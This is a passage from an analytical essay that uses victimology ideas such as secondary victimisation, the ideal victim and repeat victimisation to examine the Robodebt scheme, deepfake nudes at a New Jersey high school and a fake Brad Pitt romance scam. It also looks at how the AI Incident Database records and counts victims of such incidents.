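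Anyone who wanted an independent decision had to go through an internal review and then apply to a tribunal. Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 of the debts reached a tribunal, which would be roughly 400 cases. Many recipients paid because they assumed the government was right, and others never received the letter. Anyone judging the scheme by its tribunal cases would have seen hardly any of the harm.

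The tribunal had ruled against the department in ten cases by March 2017, but this did not stop the scheme either. The department did not appeal those rulings, and Carney explains that this kept them out of public view. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in 2017, but officials misled him.

The scheme ended only when a test case reached the Federal Court in November 2019, almost three years after the press first reported the errors. The delay harmed people who already had a debt, because they kept paying it or worrying about it, and it let the department create new debts for others. In one test case, a freedom of information request revealed that the department had underpaid the client by $480.

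### Refunds, compensation and accountability

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people. Lawyers had also brought a class action, which the department resisted until just before the hearing and then settled for $112 million, including legal costs. Clarke and colleagues estimate that this came to about $250 for each member. The courts approved the settlement in 2021, before the royal commission uncovered how officials had avoided legal advice that averaging was probably unlawful.

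The Federal Court approved a second settlement, of $548.5 million, on 23 June 2026 (SBS News, 2026, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*). About 125,000 registered claimants share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. In August, the company that had funded the case appealed over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September, the government announced that it would exempt claimants' payments from tax and income tests (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), and the bill passed that month (OPAX, 2026, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*). Without the exemption, compensation for an unlawful debt could have reduced the recipient's benefits.

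Individual officials have faced lighter consequences than many recipients hoped for. A taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times (SBS News, *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*). The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate (Open Forum, *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”*).

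The National Anti-Corruption Commission reversed its position in 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. One had misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the remaining four, including Morrison, and referred no one to prosecutors because key admissions from its own investigation are not admissible in a criminal court. Misleading the Ombudsman matters especially here because his inquiry could have helped people who already had debts.

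ACOSS (2026), the national body for welfare charities, said the findings would be devastating for victims. They may have been, but secondary victimisation is better judged by whether the investigators listened to people, explained the decision and took a reasonable time over it. The initial refusal to investigate is easier to criticise on those grounds than the eventual decision not to prosecute. A disappointing outcome is not enough in itself, because any acquittal would then count, however fairly the court had treated the complainant.

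### Evidence of distress

Most of the evidence on distress comes from people who spoke to inquiries. The Senate committee that reported in 2017 heard repeatedly of "feelings of anxiety, fear and humiliation". One person told the royal commission that recipients "were treated like criminals and cheats" (quoted in AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*). Per Capita's *Distress amplification* (2023) treats the stress of the recovery process as a main concern about the scheme.

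Jenny Miller told the commission about her son Rhys Cauzzo, who died by suicide in January 2017 after the department and then a debt collector had pursued him. The commission's report discussed three such deaths. Nobody knows the total, and it is difficult to establish how far the debt contributed to any one death. Miller is an indirect victim, though the Council of Europe's definition probably would not cover her.

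People who give evidence to an inquiry are not a random sample. Those who suffered most may be more likely to come forward, or they may be too ill or ashamed to do so. Their accounts are good evidence of what could happen and how people understood it, but they cannot show how common severe distress was, or how much of it came from the debt rather than from the department's behaviour afterwards. To separate these two causes, researchers would need to compare people whose false debts were cancelled quickly with people who spent months fighting them.

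Carney points to interview-based and similar research on online benefit systems in Norway and the United Kingdom, which describes the effort and anxiety these systems impose as *administrative burden*. The term covers the work of learning the rules, complying with them and coping with the stress. The burden is heaviest for people with the least time, money or confidence with officials. The idea overlaps with secondary victimisation but is broader, because someone can face an exhausting form without having been wronged first.

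### Where the first harm ends

The Council of Europe's definition works best when an offender harms someone and a separate institution, such as the police, then responds badly. In Robodebt, one department raised the debt, judged the objections to it and hired the collectors. It also had a financial reason to disbelieve people, because the government had announced that the package of measures that included the scheme would save $1.7 billion over five years. Much of what looks like a bad response was part of the scheme's design.

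One way to separate the first harm from secondary harms is to ask what would still have happened if the department had properly checked the debt as soon as the person objected. The shock of the letter, the hours spent looking for payslips before the first reply, and the loss of any money already taken would still have happened, so they belong to the first harm. Collection during a review, the refusal to accept evidence, the public attacks and the years of delay would not have happened, so they are secondary.

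The test misses people who never objected because they could not get through on the phone. A fairer test for them uses the date when the department knew, or should have known, that its method was wrong, which the commission put at early 2017. If someone already had an averaged debt by then, the department's failure to correct it counts as secondary victimisation, whether or not they had complained.

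In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority did use a model that learned from past cases to select claims for checking, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then often demanded a family's entire allowance back over a small mistake, and refused normal repayment plans to parents they had labelled as fraudsters. The accusation of fraud was part of the first harm, because it came before any complaint and affected how much a family had to pay. In Australia, much of the harm to complainants' reputations came after they objected. Complaint systems failed in both countries. Carney cites Maarten Bouwmeester, who has studied the Dutch case and attributes the failure of safeguards against such automated systems partly to complicated appeal procedures and a lack of legal aid. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

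The two harms are still worth recording separately, even when one institution caused both, because they need different remedies. Using real fortnightly income instead of averages would have prevented the false debts, but people who did owe money could still have had their calls go unanswered and faced aggressive debt collectors. Many of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would be needed even if every calculation were correct. For example, it told the agency to avoid language that adds to the shame of receiving benefits, to offer contact by phone and in person, and not to recover a debt while it is disputed unless the law expressly allows it. A risk assessment that measured only how often the system got the sum wrong would not show the need for these changes.

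Missing records also hid the second harm from investigators. The department had not tagged Robodebt cases, so to count those that reached the tribunal, officials had to search its debt files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings. They could not do the same for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people asked the department to reconsider, lost, and gave up. A database entry with a field for secondary victimisation could at least record that this number was unknown.

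The main objection to separate records is that "secondary" sounds like "less important". An agency could use the word to present deliberate choices, such as leaving out the phone number, as lapses in customer service. Anyone recording such a case should explain that the term refers to a harm's source, not its severity. A refund can largely settle the first harm, but it does much less for someone a minister has publicly treated as a cheat.

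## Deepfake nudes at a New Jersey high school: who is recognised as a victim

The teenage girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey received much more public sympathy than Robodebt's victims. In 2023 they learned that male classmates had been sharing deepfake nudes of them, which an AI app had made from ordinary photos. The story was national news within weeks, and a few months later a congressman reintroduced a bill against such images with one of the girls beside him. Yet the police charged nobody. The case, Incident 597 in the AI Incident Database, is a useful test of Christie's ideal victim because the girls match his description closely and the offender hardly matches it.

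### What happened at Westfield

One student and her parents later sued a boy at her school. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) describes their allegations. In the summer of 2023, the boy asked to connect with the girl's private Instagram account, and she accepted. He copied photos of her and several other girls, used an app to remove their clothes, and shared the results in a Snapchat group. The school found out in October. *Officials* (Yané, 2023) reports that seven girls had been positively identified by early November, but that one of them, 14-year-old Francesca Mani, thought there might be more than 30.

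Mani told Singer that administrators took boys aside quietly to question them, but summoned the girls by name over the school intercom. The principal then emailed parents about "a situation that resulted in widespread misinformation", calling the matter very serious and saying the school believed that any images no longer existed. The word "misinformation" is hard to reconcile with one parent's account in the AI Incident Database. She wrote that the principal had told her four people had confirmed the images of her daughter, and that the person responsible was "gone". Mani's mother, Dorota, said the district suspended the boy for only one or two days. The district offered counselling and consulted the police, but would not discuss discipline.

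The intercom announcement is a fairly clear case of secondary victimisation, because it told the whole school who the victims were. The email is more debatable. A principal has good reason to calm rumours, but a girl who read the email could easily conclude that the school doubted her.

The police never recovered an image. They could not use the school's interviews because no parent or lawyer had been present. The boy and other potential witnesses would not talk or hand over their devices. On 24 January 2024 the police told the student's family that they could not bring charges at that time, according to TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024). The police had not established how far the images had spread or whether anyone still had them. Some of the girls feared the pictures would resurface and damage their education or careers, according to Ars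 Technica's *Teen boys use AI to make fake nudes of classmates* (2023).

Richards and colleagues used the reports in the database to trace the reaction. First, one parent wrote a letter urging others to demand a better response. A group of parents then wrote an account of their dealings with the school. The town council acknowledged the incident, and British newspapers covered the story. Mani started a website and a charity for victims of AI misuse, and lobbied in Washington with her mother. State Senator Jon Bramnick agreed to co-sponsor a state bill after meeting some of the girls. The student who sued asked for $150,000 for each time the boy had shared the images, and a federal judge ordered the boy not to share them or delete any data (Moen (2024), in *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation*).

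### The law since 2023

At the time, it was unclear whether the boys had broken any law. The US Justice Department said federal child pornography law already covered such images, but could not point to a prosecution. Shane Vogt, the student's lawyer, explained in Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* that he had also found workable claims under existing law.

Legislators have since removed much of the doubt. Making or distributing such images has been a third-degree offence in New Jersey since 2025, with a possible prison term and a fine of up to $30,000 (New Jersey 101.5, a radio station). The federal Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images without consent. Almost every state now has criminal rules on deepfakes, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*.

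Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required online platforms to remove such an image, and any duplicates, within 48 hours of a valid request. The rule covers websites, apps and services that host users' content, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088 (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). The FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces the rule and runs a website for complaints. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises using the website if a platform has not acted after 48 hours.

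The Act does less about the apps that make the images. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" companies, but it objected to their giving people no way to request removal, not to their offering the tool. Minnesota went further and banned the technology. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block that law, which Masnick considers unconstitutionally broad (*The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, 2026).

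The new rules would have only partly helped the Westfield girls. Prosecutors would have had a clearer offence to charge but no more evidence. A girl who knows about an image only from classmates' gossip would also struggle to tell a platform what to remove. Even in the civil case, Vogt found it hard to get information because people invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

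### How well the case fits Christie's description

The girls have most of the attributes of the victim in Christie's example. They were 14 or 15, the original photos showed them clothed, and posting a picture of oneself is as ordinary as walking home at midday. Accepting a classmate's request to see a private account is hardly reckless, though early victimologists might have assigned some blame to the girl who did so.

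The offender fits the stereotype badly. He was a schoolboy, he knew his victims, and his father telephoned the girl's mother on the day she learned of the pictures. Mani said she had expected "creeps online" to do this, not a classmate. Her mother wanted the boys held accountable but added, "They are teenagers. They will make mistakes." The offender's name was hidden only from the public, because the court papers use his initials.

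Richards and colleagues nevertheless use the case to illustrate incidents with no known developer or deployer. The AI Incident Database now lists the developers of an app called ClothOff as the alleged developer, and "unnamed male students" as the deployer. ClothOff fits the role of a big, bad stranger much better than the students do. In October 2025 the student sued the company behind it, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and two people in Belarus who she alleges run it. ClothOff replied that its service cannot be used to make sexual images of children. By the time of the lawsuit, the girls had been publicly recognised as victims for two years. Either an ideal victim does not need a big, bad stranger as the offender, or alarm about the technology had already put the technology in that role.

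The case also fits Dignan's extra condition, that the victim can be heard without threatening strong vested interests. Westfield is affluent, and Dorota Mani, who founded a preschool, had the confidence to confront the school board in public. The early bills mostly targeted people who share the images. Richards and colleagues observe that the public debate overlooked how social media companies help these people stay hidden.

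But Christie's attributes don't explain why schools in New Jersey, California and Washington responded so differently to girls with much the same claim to sympathy. In Beverly Hills, also affluent, administrators told all district parents about an "Appalling Misuse of Artificial Intelligence" and called the police, and the school board approved five expulsions two weeks later. At Issaquah High School near Seattle, a detective asked why the school had not reported fake images of 14- and 15-year-olds, and an assistant principal asked what she was supposed to report.

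A case in Louisiana shows how quickly a victim can lose that sympathy. In August 2025 a 13-year-old and her friends told their school that boys were sharing AI-made nudes of them. A sheriff's deputy searched social media and found nothing, and the principal doubted the girls, later explaining that "Kids lie a lot." That afternoon the girl saw a boy showing the pictures on the school bus and hit him repeatedly. The district expelled her, and she spent more than ten weeks away from the school. The sheriff's department charged two boys, each with ten counts under a new state law, and did not charge her (Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*). The superintendent told the school board, "Sometimes in life we can be both victims and perpetrators," and the board let her return.

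This fits van Dijk's view that people withdraw sympathy from victims who are not passive. But a school would probably punish anyone who stamped on a classmate, so the expulsion alone does not prove that the district denied she was a victim. The principal's disbelief is better evidence that the school failed to recognise her as one, because it came before the fight on the bus.

Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, tested some of these judgements by experiment. They showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia one AI-generated nude of a Black, East Asian or white man or woman. They asked participants to imagine that someone had made the image from a clothed photo on social media and shared it there, then to rate the victim's blame, the perpetrator's responsibility and the harm done from 1 to 5.

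Participants thought that sharing the image harmed women more than men (4.22 against 4.07), which agrees with *The ideal victim through other(s’) eyes*, where being female is one of Christie's criteria. The difference is small, and they did not blame one sex significantly more than the other. Americans blamed victims more than Britons did for the image being made (2.58 against 2.26). They also thought its creation had harmed Black women less (3.78) than East Asian women (4.05) or white women (4.11). That gap suggests that some victims of identical abuse would find it harder to be recognised as victims. These findings may not carry over to the New Jersey case, however, because the images showed adults and rating harm in a survey is very different from writing to a senator.

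### Which incidents get a response

Since 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged reports that contain a "response", meaning an official public acknowledgement by the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, covering 48 of the 962 incidents. Hardly any met the definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, and others quoted a company's answer to a journalist.

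Richards and colleagues count five official responses, but they give the total number of tagged reports once as 64 and once as 163. The figure of 163 is almost certainly right, because they also report that 97 per cent of tagged reports do not meet the definition, and five is 3 per cent of 163.

Of the 48 incidents, 29 per cent had no known developer or deployer, compared with 9.4 per cent of all incidents. One organisation was both developer and deployer in 33 per cent of the 48, compared with 45 per cent of all incidents. The table gives these percentages as approximate numbers, and the final column is calculated from them.

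| Developer and deployer | All incidents | Incidents with a tagged response | Share with a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither known | 90 | 14 | 15% |
| Same organisation | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| All others | 439 | 18 | 4% |

If the editors had picked the 48 incidents at random, four or five would have been anonymous, and 14 is far too many to be due to chance. The shortfall for single organisations is much weaker evidence. Chance could plausibly explain why there were 16 of these incidents instead of the expected 22 or so, and they attracted responses about as often as the "others" did. Their share of the 48 is smaller mainly because the anonymous share is so large. The figures therefore support the conclusion of Richards and colleagues that a known culprit does not make a response more likely, but they hardly show that it makes one less likely.

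The 15 per cent does not measure accountability either. If nobody knows who built or used a system, no developer or deployer can respond officially, so every tagged response to these 14 incidents must have come from someone else.

### Why Westfield drew so many

Incident 597 has 21 tagged responses, about one in eight of the total. Sympathy for the girls probably contributed. But the other two incidents with unusually many responses are *Sports Illustrated*'s alleged use of fake AI authors and, it appears, Google's Gemini chatbot drawing racially diverse Nazis. Neither has a victim like Christie's old woman, so controversy can evidently produce responses without such a victim.

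Novelty would explain all three. Westfield was among the first schools to acknowledge such a case publicly, and its story was more surprising in 2023 than it would be now. A later case at Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania involved 347 images and videos and 60 victims (OECD, *AI Deepfake Porn Scandal at US School*, 2025). Students and parents sued that school in June 2026 (O'Brien, *Pa. school sued over deepfake nude images of students*, 2026). If novelty matters most, cases like Lancaster should have attracted fewer responses than Westfield, even with more victims.

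Richards and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the lack of legal recourse moved people to act. The campaigners asked for new laws, and recourse is scarce elsewhere too. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* describes a study in which none of the perpetrators interviewed had faced legal consequences. At Westfield, though, the police blamed a lack of evidence at least as much as gaps in the law. The new legislation makes this explanation testable, since demands for action should fall if the legal gap caused them.

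Editors' choices could explain some of the pattern independently of public reaction. The database holds 57 reports on Westfield, compared with about five for the average incident, and many of the 57 retell the same *Wall Street Journal* story. The 48 incidents with responses average 13 reports each, and the rest average between four and five. More reports give an editor more chances to find something to tag, although a public outcry would also generate more reports. Editors began tagging only in 2023, which may have favoured recent events such as deepfakes.

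The 48 incidents show what kinds of response occur, and a well-documented case like Westfield can show their order. But the incidents cannot separate the four explanations, because those that are new also tend to be poorly covered by law and heavily reported. Sorting the 14 anonymous incidents by the victim's age, the year and the law in force would leave one or two in each group. The comparison would also need details that the Westfield entry's labels omit. They list the harmed parties as Francesca Mani and "unnamed female students", with no ages and no sign that they knew the boy, and file the case under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

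## The fake Brad Pitt romance scam: counting repeat victims

The pictures at Westfield harmed several girls, and the editors of the AI Incident Database filed the episode under one number. They also gave one number to the case of a French woman who sent money to scammers 18 times. According to the database's *Incident 901*, the scammers used AI-altered images to pose as Brad Pitt for 18 months and took about $850,000 from her. A single entry saves the editors work, but it counts 18 losses as one. Crimes against the same person often come in a series, and stepping in after an early one can prevent some of the rest.

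### Eighteen payments

French television identified the woman, a 53-year-old interior designer, only as Anne. According to the BBC's *French woman duped by AI Brad Pitt faces mockery online* (2025), she downloaded Instagram in February 2023, while married to a wealthy entrepreneur. Someone claiming to be Pitt's mother contacted her immediately and said her son needed a woman just like her. "Pitt" wrote the next day. He later said he had tried to send her luxury gifts but could not pay the customs charges because his divorce from Angelina Jolie had frozen his bank accounts, and Anne paid €9,000.

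Then he told her he needed money to treat kidney cancer, and sent AI-generated photos of himself in a hospital bed. *Viral scam* (Mouriquand, 2025) adds that a fake doctor emailed her to say Pitt was fighting to survive. Anne, who was in remission from cancer herself, kept paying. The scammers took her entire divorce settlement of €775,000. Her daughter spent more than a year trying to change her mind.

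When magazines printed pictures of the real Pitt with a new girlfriend, the scammers sent Anne a news bulletin in which an AI-generated presenter announced that Pitt was in an exclusive relationship with Anne. This reassured her for a while, but she broke off contact in June 2024, after the real couple made their relationship official. A "Special FBI Agent John Smith" then asked her for money, and she went to the police.

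Anne's case does not fit von Hentig's claim that a confidence man cannot cheat an honest person. Nobody offered her a dishonest gain. She told the television channel TF1 that she thought she "might be saving a man's life".

TF1 broadcast Anne's story on 12 January 2025, and hundreds of people mocked her online. Netflix France advertised four films starring the real Brad Pitt, and Toulouse football club invited her to meet him at a match, then apologised. TF1 withdrew the programme, which had reported that she was broke and had tried to end her life three times. Because the mockery was a response to the crime, it is secondary victimisation and doesn't add to the number of times scammers defrauded her.

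In 2026 Anne took legal action against two banks. *Woman defrauded of €830,000 by fake Brad Pitt sues two banks* (Bidard) reports her complaint that they approved 18 payments without questioning them. Some payment references mentioned surgery or a kidney transplant for "William Bradley Pitt", according to *French woman in her 50s loses €830,000 to 'fake' Brad Pitt* (Kim, 2026). In routine activity theory, the banks were the capable guardians who might have stepped in. If Anne is right, they had 18 chances to do so, and recording the fraud as one incident leaves 17 of them uncounted.

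### Measuring repeats

Two numbers are enough to work out how common repeat victimisation is over a set period:

Share of repeats = (crimes − victims) ÷ crimes

Subtracting the number of victims from the number of crimes removes each person's first crime and leaves only the repeats. In *Preventing repeat and near repeat crime concentrations*, Farrell and Pease (2017) give American figures of 3.6 robberies and 1.3 robbery victims per 100 people. The share of robberies that happened to someone already robbed that year is therefore (3.6 − 1.3) ÷ 3.6, or 63.9 per cent. The same calculation gives 58.3 per cent for theft from the person, 77.3 per cent for assault, and 82.6 per cent for rape and sexual assault.

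These percentages are easy to misread. Suppose one person suffers one robbery and another suffers three. There are four crimes and two victims, so half the crimes are repeats, but 75 per cent of the crimes happened to a repeat victim. Farrell and Pease use both readings to describe their table, and only the first matches the arithmetic.

The formula also doesn't show how unevenly repeat crimes are spread across the population. Farrell and Pease cite a study in which 16 per cent of the population suffered a property crime, but 2 per cent suffered 44 per cent of all property crimes. For personal crimes, 1 per cent of the population suffered 59 per cent of the total.

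The count of repeat victims also depends on the period chosen. If someone is robbed in December and again in January, an annual survey records one victim in each year and no repeats. This is one reason surveys undercount repeat victims.

### Why crimes repeat

Farrell and Pease combine three explanations.

- *Flag*: lasting characteristics make a target attractive to any offender. A shop that displays valuable goods will tempt one thief after another.
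- *Boost*: the first crime raises the chance of the next, usually because the offender has learned something. A burglar now knows the layout of the house and how to get out.
- *Interaction*: some places bring many offenders and suitable targets together with too few people to intervene, so anyone who spends time there runs a higher risk.

Flag and boost are hard to tell apart because a flag alone can make it look as if the first crime caused the second. Imagine 1,000 people whose risk of losing money to a scammer stays the same whether or not they have been scammed before. In any year, 100 of them have a 20 per cent chance of losing money and the other 900 have a 1 per cent chance. In the first year there will be about 29 victims, 20 from the small group and nine from the large one. About four of those 29 will lose money again the next year, which is 14 per cent, nearly five times the 2.9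 per cent rate for the whole population.

Researchers have found that repeat crimes against the same person tend to come soon after the previous one. This suggests boost, in which being a victim once raises the risk of becoming one again, since traits such as loneliness or wealth don't usually fade in a few weeks. But the same pattern could appear without boost, because the people most at risk also tend to become victims again soonest.

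If boost explains most repeats, protection matters most in the weeks after the first crime, but if flag explains most of them, protection has to last as long as the trait does.

Anne's case fits all three explanations, perhaps too easily. She was new to social media and was about to receive a large divorce settlement. But the first message came as soon as she joined Instagram, when a stranger probably didn't know much about her money. The €9,000 payment is more plausibly a boost, because it showed the scammers that she would pay. Kim reports that the requests for hospital money came after "Pitt" learned of her settlement. The interaction explanation fits because a social network puts an inexperienced user within reach of many scammers.

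The accounts also disagree about the divorce. According to the database entry, the scammers reportedly led her to leave her husband, while Mouriquand writes that she was already going through the divorce when the messages started. The divorce is therefore a harm of the scam in the first account but a risk factor for it in the second.

#### Near repeats

Crimes also cluster on similar targets. After a burglary, the neighbours face a higher risk for a short time, and criminologists call burglaries of these neighbours *near repeats*. Farrell and Pease extend the term to other kinds of similarity, such as thefts of the same model of phone.

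Fake-celebrity scams resemble near repeats in this wider sense. Fortune's *Fake Brad Pitt swindles €352,000 from two Spanish victims* (2024) reports that Spanish police arrested five people accused of posing as Pitt and cheating two women out of €325,000 (the headline figure seems to be a slip). García-Trevijano's *The 'fake Brad Pitt' romance scam goes to trial in Granada* (2026) reports that a fake Brad Pitt case with 17 defendants went to trial there in July 2026. The Belgian police's *The "Love Scammers" have already caused millions of euros to be lost* describes a Quebecer who lost about €245,000 to a fake Lara Fabian, and a woman in her seventies who met a fake Pierre Garnier.

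This doesn't mean that one gang was responsible. Burglars often return to a street they know, but strangers can use the same scam script. The near repeat is much more useful here for warning people like the last victim than for identifying the offender.

### From Kirkholt to bank transfers

The best-known attempt to prevent repeat victimisation was on the Kirkholt housing estate near Manchester in the 1980s. Researchers found that households that had already been burgled were more likely than others to be burgled. The project made their doors and windows more secure, especially where the burglar had got in, and encouraged the nearest neighbours to keep watch. Repeat burglaries stopped and the overall burglary rate fell sharply.

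A later project in Huddersfield gave first-time victims a "bronze" response, second-time victims a "silver" one, and people who had suffered more crimes a "gold" one. This directs the most help to the people at greatest risk, and it doesn't require anyone to know whether flag or boost explains that risk.

Researchers have since evaluated more than 30 projects, mostly in Australia, Britain and the United States. Burglary fell in 17 of the 24 projects whose results Farrell and Pease chart. That is weak evidence on its own, since many common crimes were in long-term decline anyway. The most comprehensive review, by Grove and colleagues in 2012, found that the projects prevented more than a fifth of crimes on average. But results varied widely, and copying Kirkholt's measures did not guarantee the same success.

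Most of the projects dealt with burglary, so they may not work as well against romance scams. A burgled family wants the new lock, but someone in the middle of a romance scam may resent whoever tries to stop it. Anne said her daughter would apologise once Anne had met Pitt in person. Farrell and Pease's conclusion that advice alone often fails, because victims may be unable or unwilling to act on it, probably still applies. Anne's daughter advised her for over a year. The closest equivalent to a new lock would be a bank that delayed the transfer.

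### How counting rules hide repeats

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, used to count no more than five crimes of the same kind against any one victim in its crime survey. A cap helps keep a few people with very high totals from making national estimates jump from year to year, but those people suffer most. If nine victims suffer one crime each and a tenth suffers 30, the true total is 39 crimes, of which 74 per cent are repeats. With a cap of five, the total falls to 14 and the share of repeats to 29 per cent.

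The Home Office was reviewing its rules when Farrell and Pease wrote. In 2019 the Office for National Statistics, which now runs the survey, replaced the cap with a separate limit for each type of crime, set at the 98th percentile of the number of incidents that victims report. The new limits affect far fewer people, but they still lower the counts for victims who report the most incidents.

The AI Incident Database has a stricter rule than either, and its editors normally treat a connected series of events as one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors not to create extra incidents "merely to multiply records for every post, image, transaction, or target". A separate entry is appropriate only if the smaller event has its own documentation and the entry would be useful to someone searching for that event.

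The table applies the formula to Anne's case. The percentages show how much the result depends on the rule, but they do not measure her risk of further fraud.

| Rule for counting | Crimes | Victims | Share of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident for the whole episode | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| The romance scam and the fake FBI agent | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Each payment, with a cap of five | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| Each payment | 18 | 1 | 94% |

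A lawyer might reasonably say that one continuous deception is one crime, however many payments it involves. The fake FBI agent's approach is a stronger candidate for a second crime, depending on who he was. The BBC attributes it to "scammers", which could mean the same people, whereas LADbible describes an opportunist trying to take another £4,200. If he was a newcomer, someone had learned that Anne had paid before, and the boost from the first fraud had passed to a different offender.

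The payment is still the more useful unit for preventing the harm, since each one required a separate decision by Anne and by her bank. The editors have good reasons to use a larger unit. They work from news stories, which rarely list every transfer, and 18 nearly identical entries would make the database harder to search and make romance scams look far more common than crashes.

Under the guide, an ongoing episode should take the date when the harm began. Belgian police place Anne's losses between February 2023 and June 2024, but Incident 901 has the date of the television programme, 12 January 2025. Although the editor's notes explain the chronology, anyone who counts incidents by year from the date field alone will put Anne's losses in 2025, after she had stopped paying.

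Eight of the entry's 23 reports are mainly about people other than Anne. Seven concern a man in Southampton who lost £200 to a fake Jennifer Aniston, and one concerns a woman involved with a fake Owen Wilson. The entry's list of harmed parties consists of Anne, Brad Pitt and "General public susceptible to AI-enhanced scams", and does not name the man or the woman. A researcher who counted this entry as one crime with one victim would undercount crimes and victims.

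### Repeated failures and repeated victims

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the same difficulty in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Editors can record one umbrella event or treat the harm to each family as its own incident. They also point out that it is hard to say when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care.

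The database can record repeated incidents as *variants*. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on record. The paper's example is a face recognition system at Israeli checkpoints that misidentifies Palestinians. Each new mistake would be a variant of the first, with its own number after a decimal point, so editors would not have to investigate every case from the beginning.

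Variants show that a system keeps failing, but not whether it keeps failing the same person. Ten variants could be ten people whom guards each stopped once, or one person whom guards stopped ten times on the way to work. An engineer may need to make the same repair in both cases, but the person stopped ten times has a problem that people stopped once do not.

The two kinds of repetition overlap in Robodebt. One system raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, by Carney's count. If each debt counts as one harm, the formula gives (794,000 − 526,000) ÷ 794,000, so about 34 per cent of the debts went to someone who already had one. Counting only debts would overstate the number of victims, and counting only people would leave out that some of them had to fight the department more than once.

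The same person can also be harmed through different systems. If one scammer used generated photos against someone in March and another used a cloned voice in June, the database would treat these as separate incidents, and nothing would link them unless the editors named the victim in both. Editors usually should not do that, and Atherton and McGregor advise them to tag the group first, with a tag such as "elderly scam victims", and to leave out a private person's name when it adds nothing. This sensibly protects people who may already have been mocked, but it also makes repeat victims impossible to trace.

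The database excludes some repeats because it includes only harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without AI. No report describes the fake FBI agent using AI, so his approach to Anne would not qualify by itself, even though it may have resulted directly from the first scam.

### Repeat fraud and what AI adds to it

The evidence on repeat fraud is thinner than on burglary. Farrell and Pease describe repeat fraud as highly prevalent, but the study they cite dates from 2001. They also report a study of attacks on 6,684 computer sites, in which 27 per cent suffered at least three attacks and the ten worst-hit averaged 369 each. Repeats were most likely in the first week. However, these findings may not apply to fraud against people, because attacks on sites can be automatic and people may become more cautious after losing their savings.

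Figures on romance scams often don't measure repeat victimization. According to a HuffPost report in Incident 901, almost 70,000 people told the US FTC about a romance scam in 2022, with losses totaling $1.3 billion. That averages roughly $18,600 each, but the figures don't show whether a person lost it in one payment or several.

Romance scams predate AI, and it is hard to say how much Anne would have lost without AI. Judging by the order of events in the BBC's account, it may have done less to start the scam than to keep her in it. She paid the €9,000 before the hospital photos arrived. The photos came with the much larger requests, and the artificial newsreader appeared when she was close to giving up.

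Anne searched for the hospital photos online, found nothing, and concluded that Pitt had taken them just for her. Her search could have exposed photos stolen from a magazine, but a newly generated image has no earlier copy to find. Careful people can therefore end up more convinced after checking.

One case cannot show whether AI makes repeat victimization more common. Researchers would need to count the payments in each scam and compare scams with and without generated images, but incident records don't currently include that count.

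### When marking victims becomes profiling

If past victims face a higher risk, a bank could flag their accounts and call them before releasing an unusual transfer. Criminals would want this list, since fraudsters look for people who have already paid. A bank might also use the flag to refuse credit, and customers who feared this would have a good reason not to report a scam.

Farrell and Pease argue that using past victimisation is less divisive than giving extra protection to a whole group, such as all elderly people. That is a fair point, because a person's own history is a better reason for a phone call than their age. But predictions based on past victimisation are still often wrong. In the example of 1,000 people, if a bank marked all 29 victims, about 25 of them would not lose money the next year. A needless phone call would do those people little harm, but a frozen account could do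 them a great deal.

The mark could also expire. If boost explains most repeats, a few months might cover the period of highest risk, and the bank would have no reason to keep the record longer.

Predictive policing is a less helpful use of the same research. Because repeats and near repeats indicate where the next crime is likely, researchers began to use them to forecast crime on maps, and police forces took up the idea. Farrell and Pease note that at least one company, PredPol, appears to have grown out of this work. Burgled households at Kirkholt got better locks, whereas police use a forecast to send officers to a street, where they may treat the residents as suspects. If officers record more crime there because they are present to see it, police may send them back after the next forecast.

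The risk is greater still for violent crime. People who admit to violence are also more likely to suffer it, as in Dignan's survey figures, so a police list of repeat victims of violence is also a list of possible offenders, and officers will probably use it that way at times.

Banks can flag accounts suspected of fraud instead of marking the victims. In May 2026, the French central bank launched a register that lets banks and other payment providers share reports of accounts that fraudsters may be using (Banque de France, 2026). It follows a law that the French parliament passed unanimously in November 2025. The register can still harm an innocent account holder whom a bank reports by mistake, but it doesn't require a list of people who have lost money.

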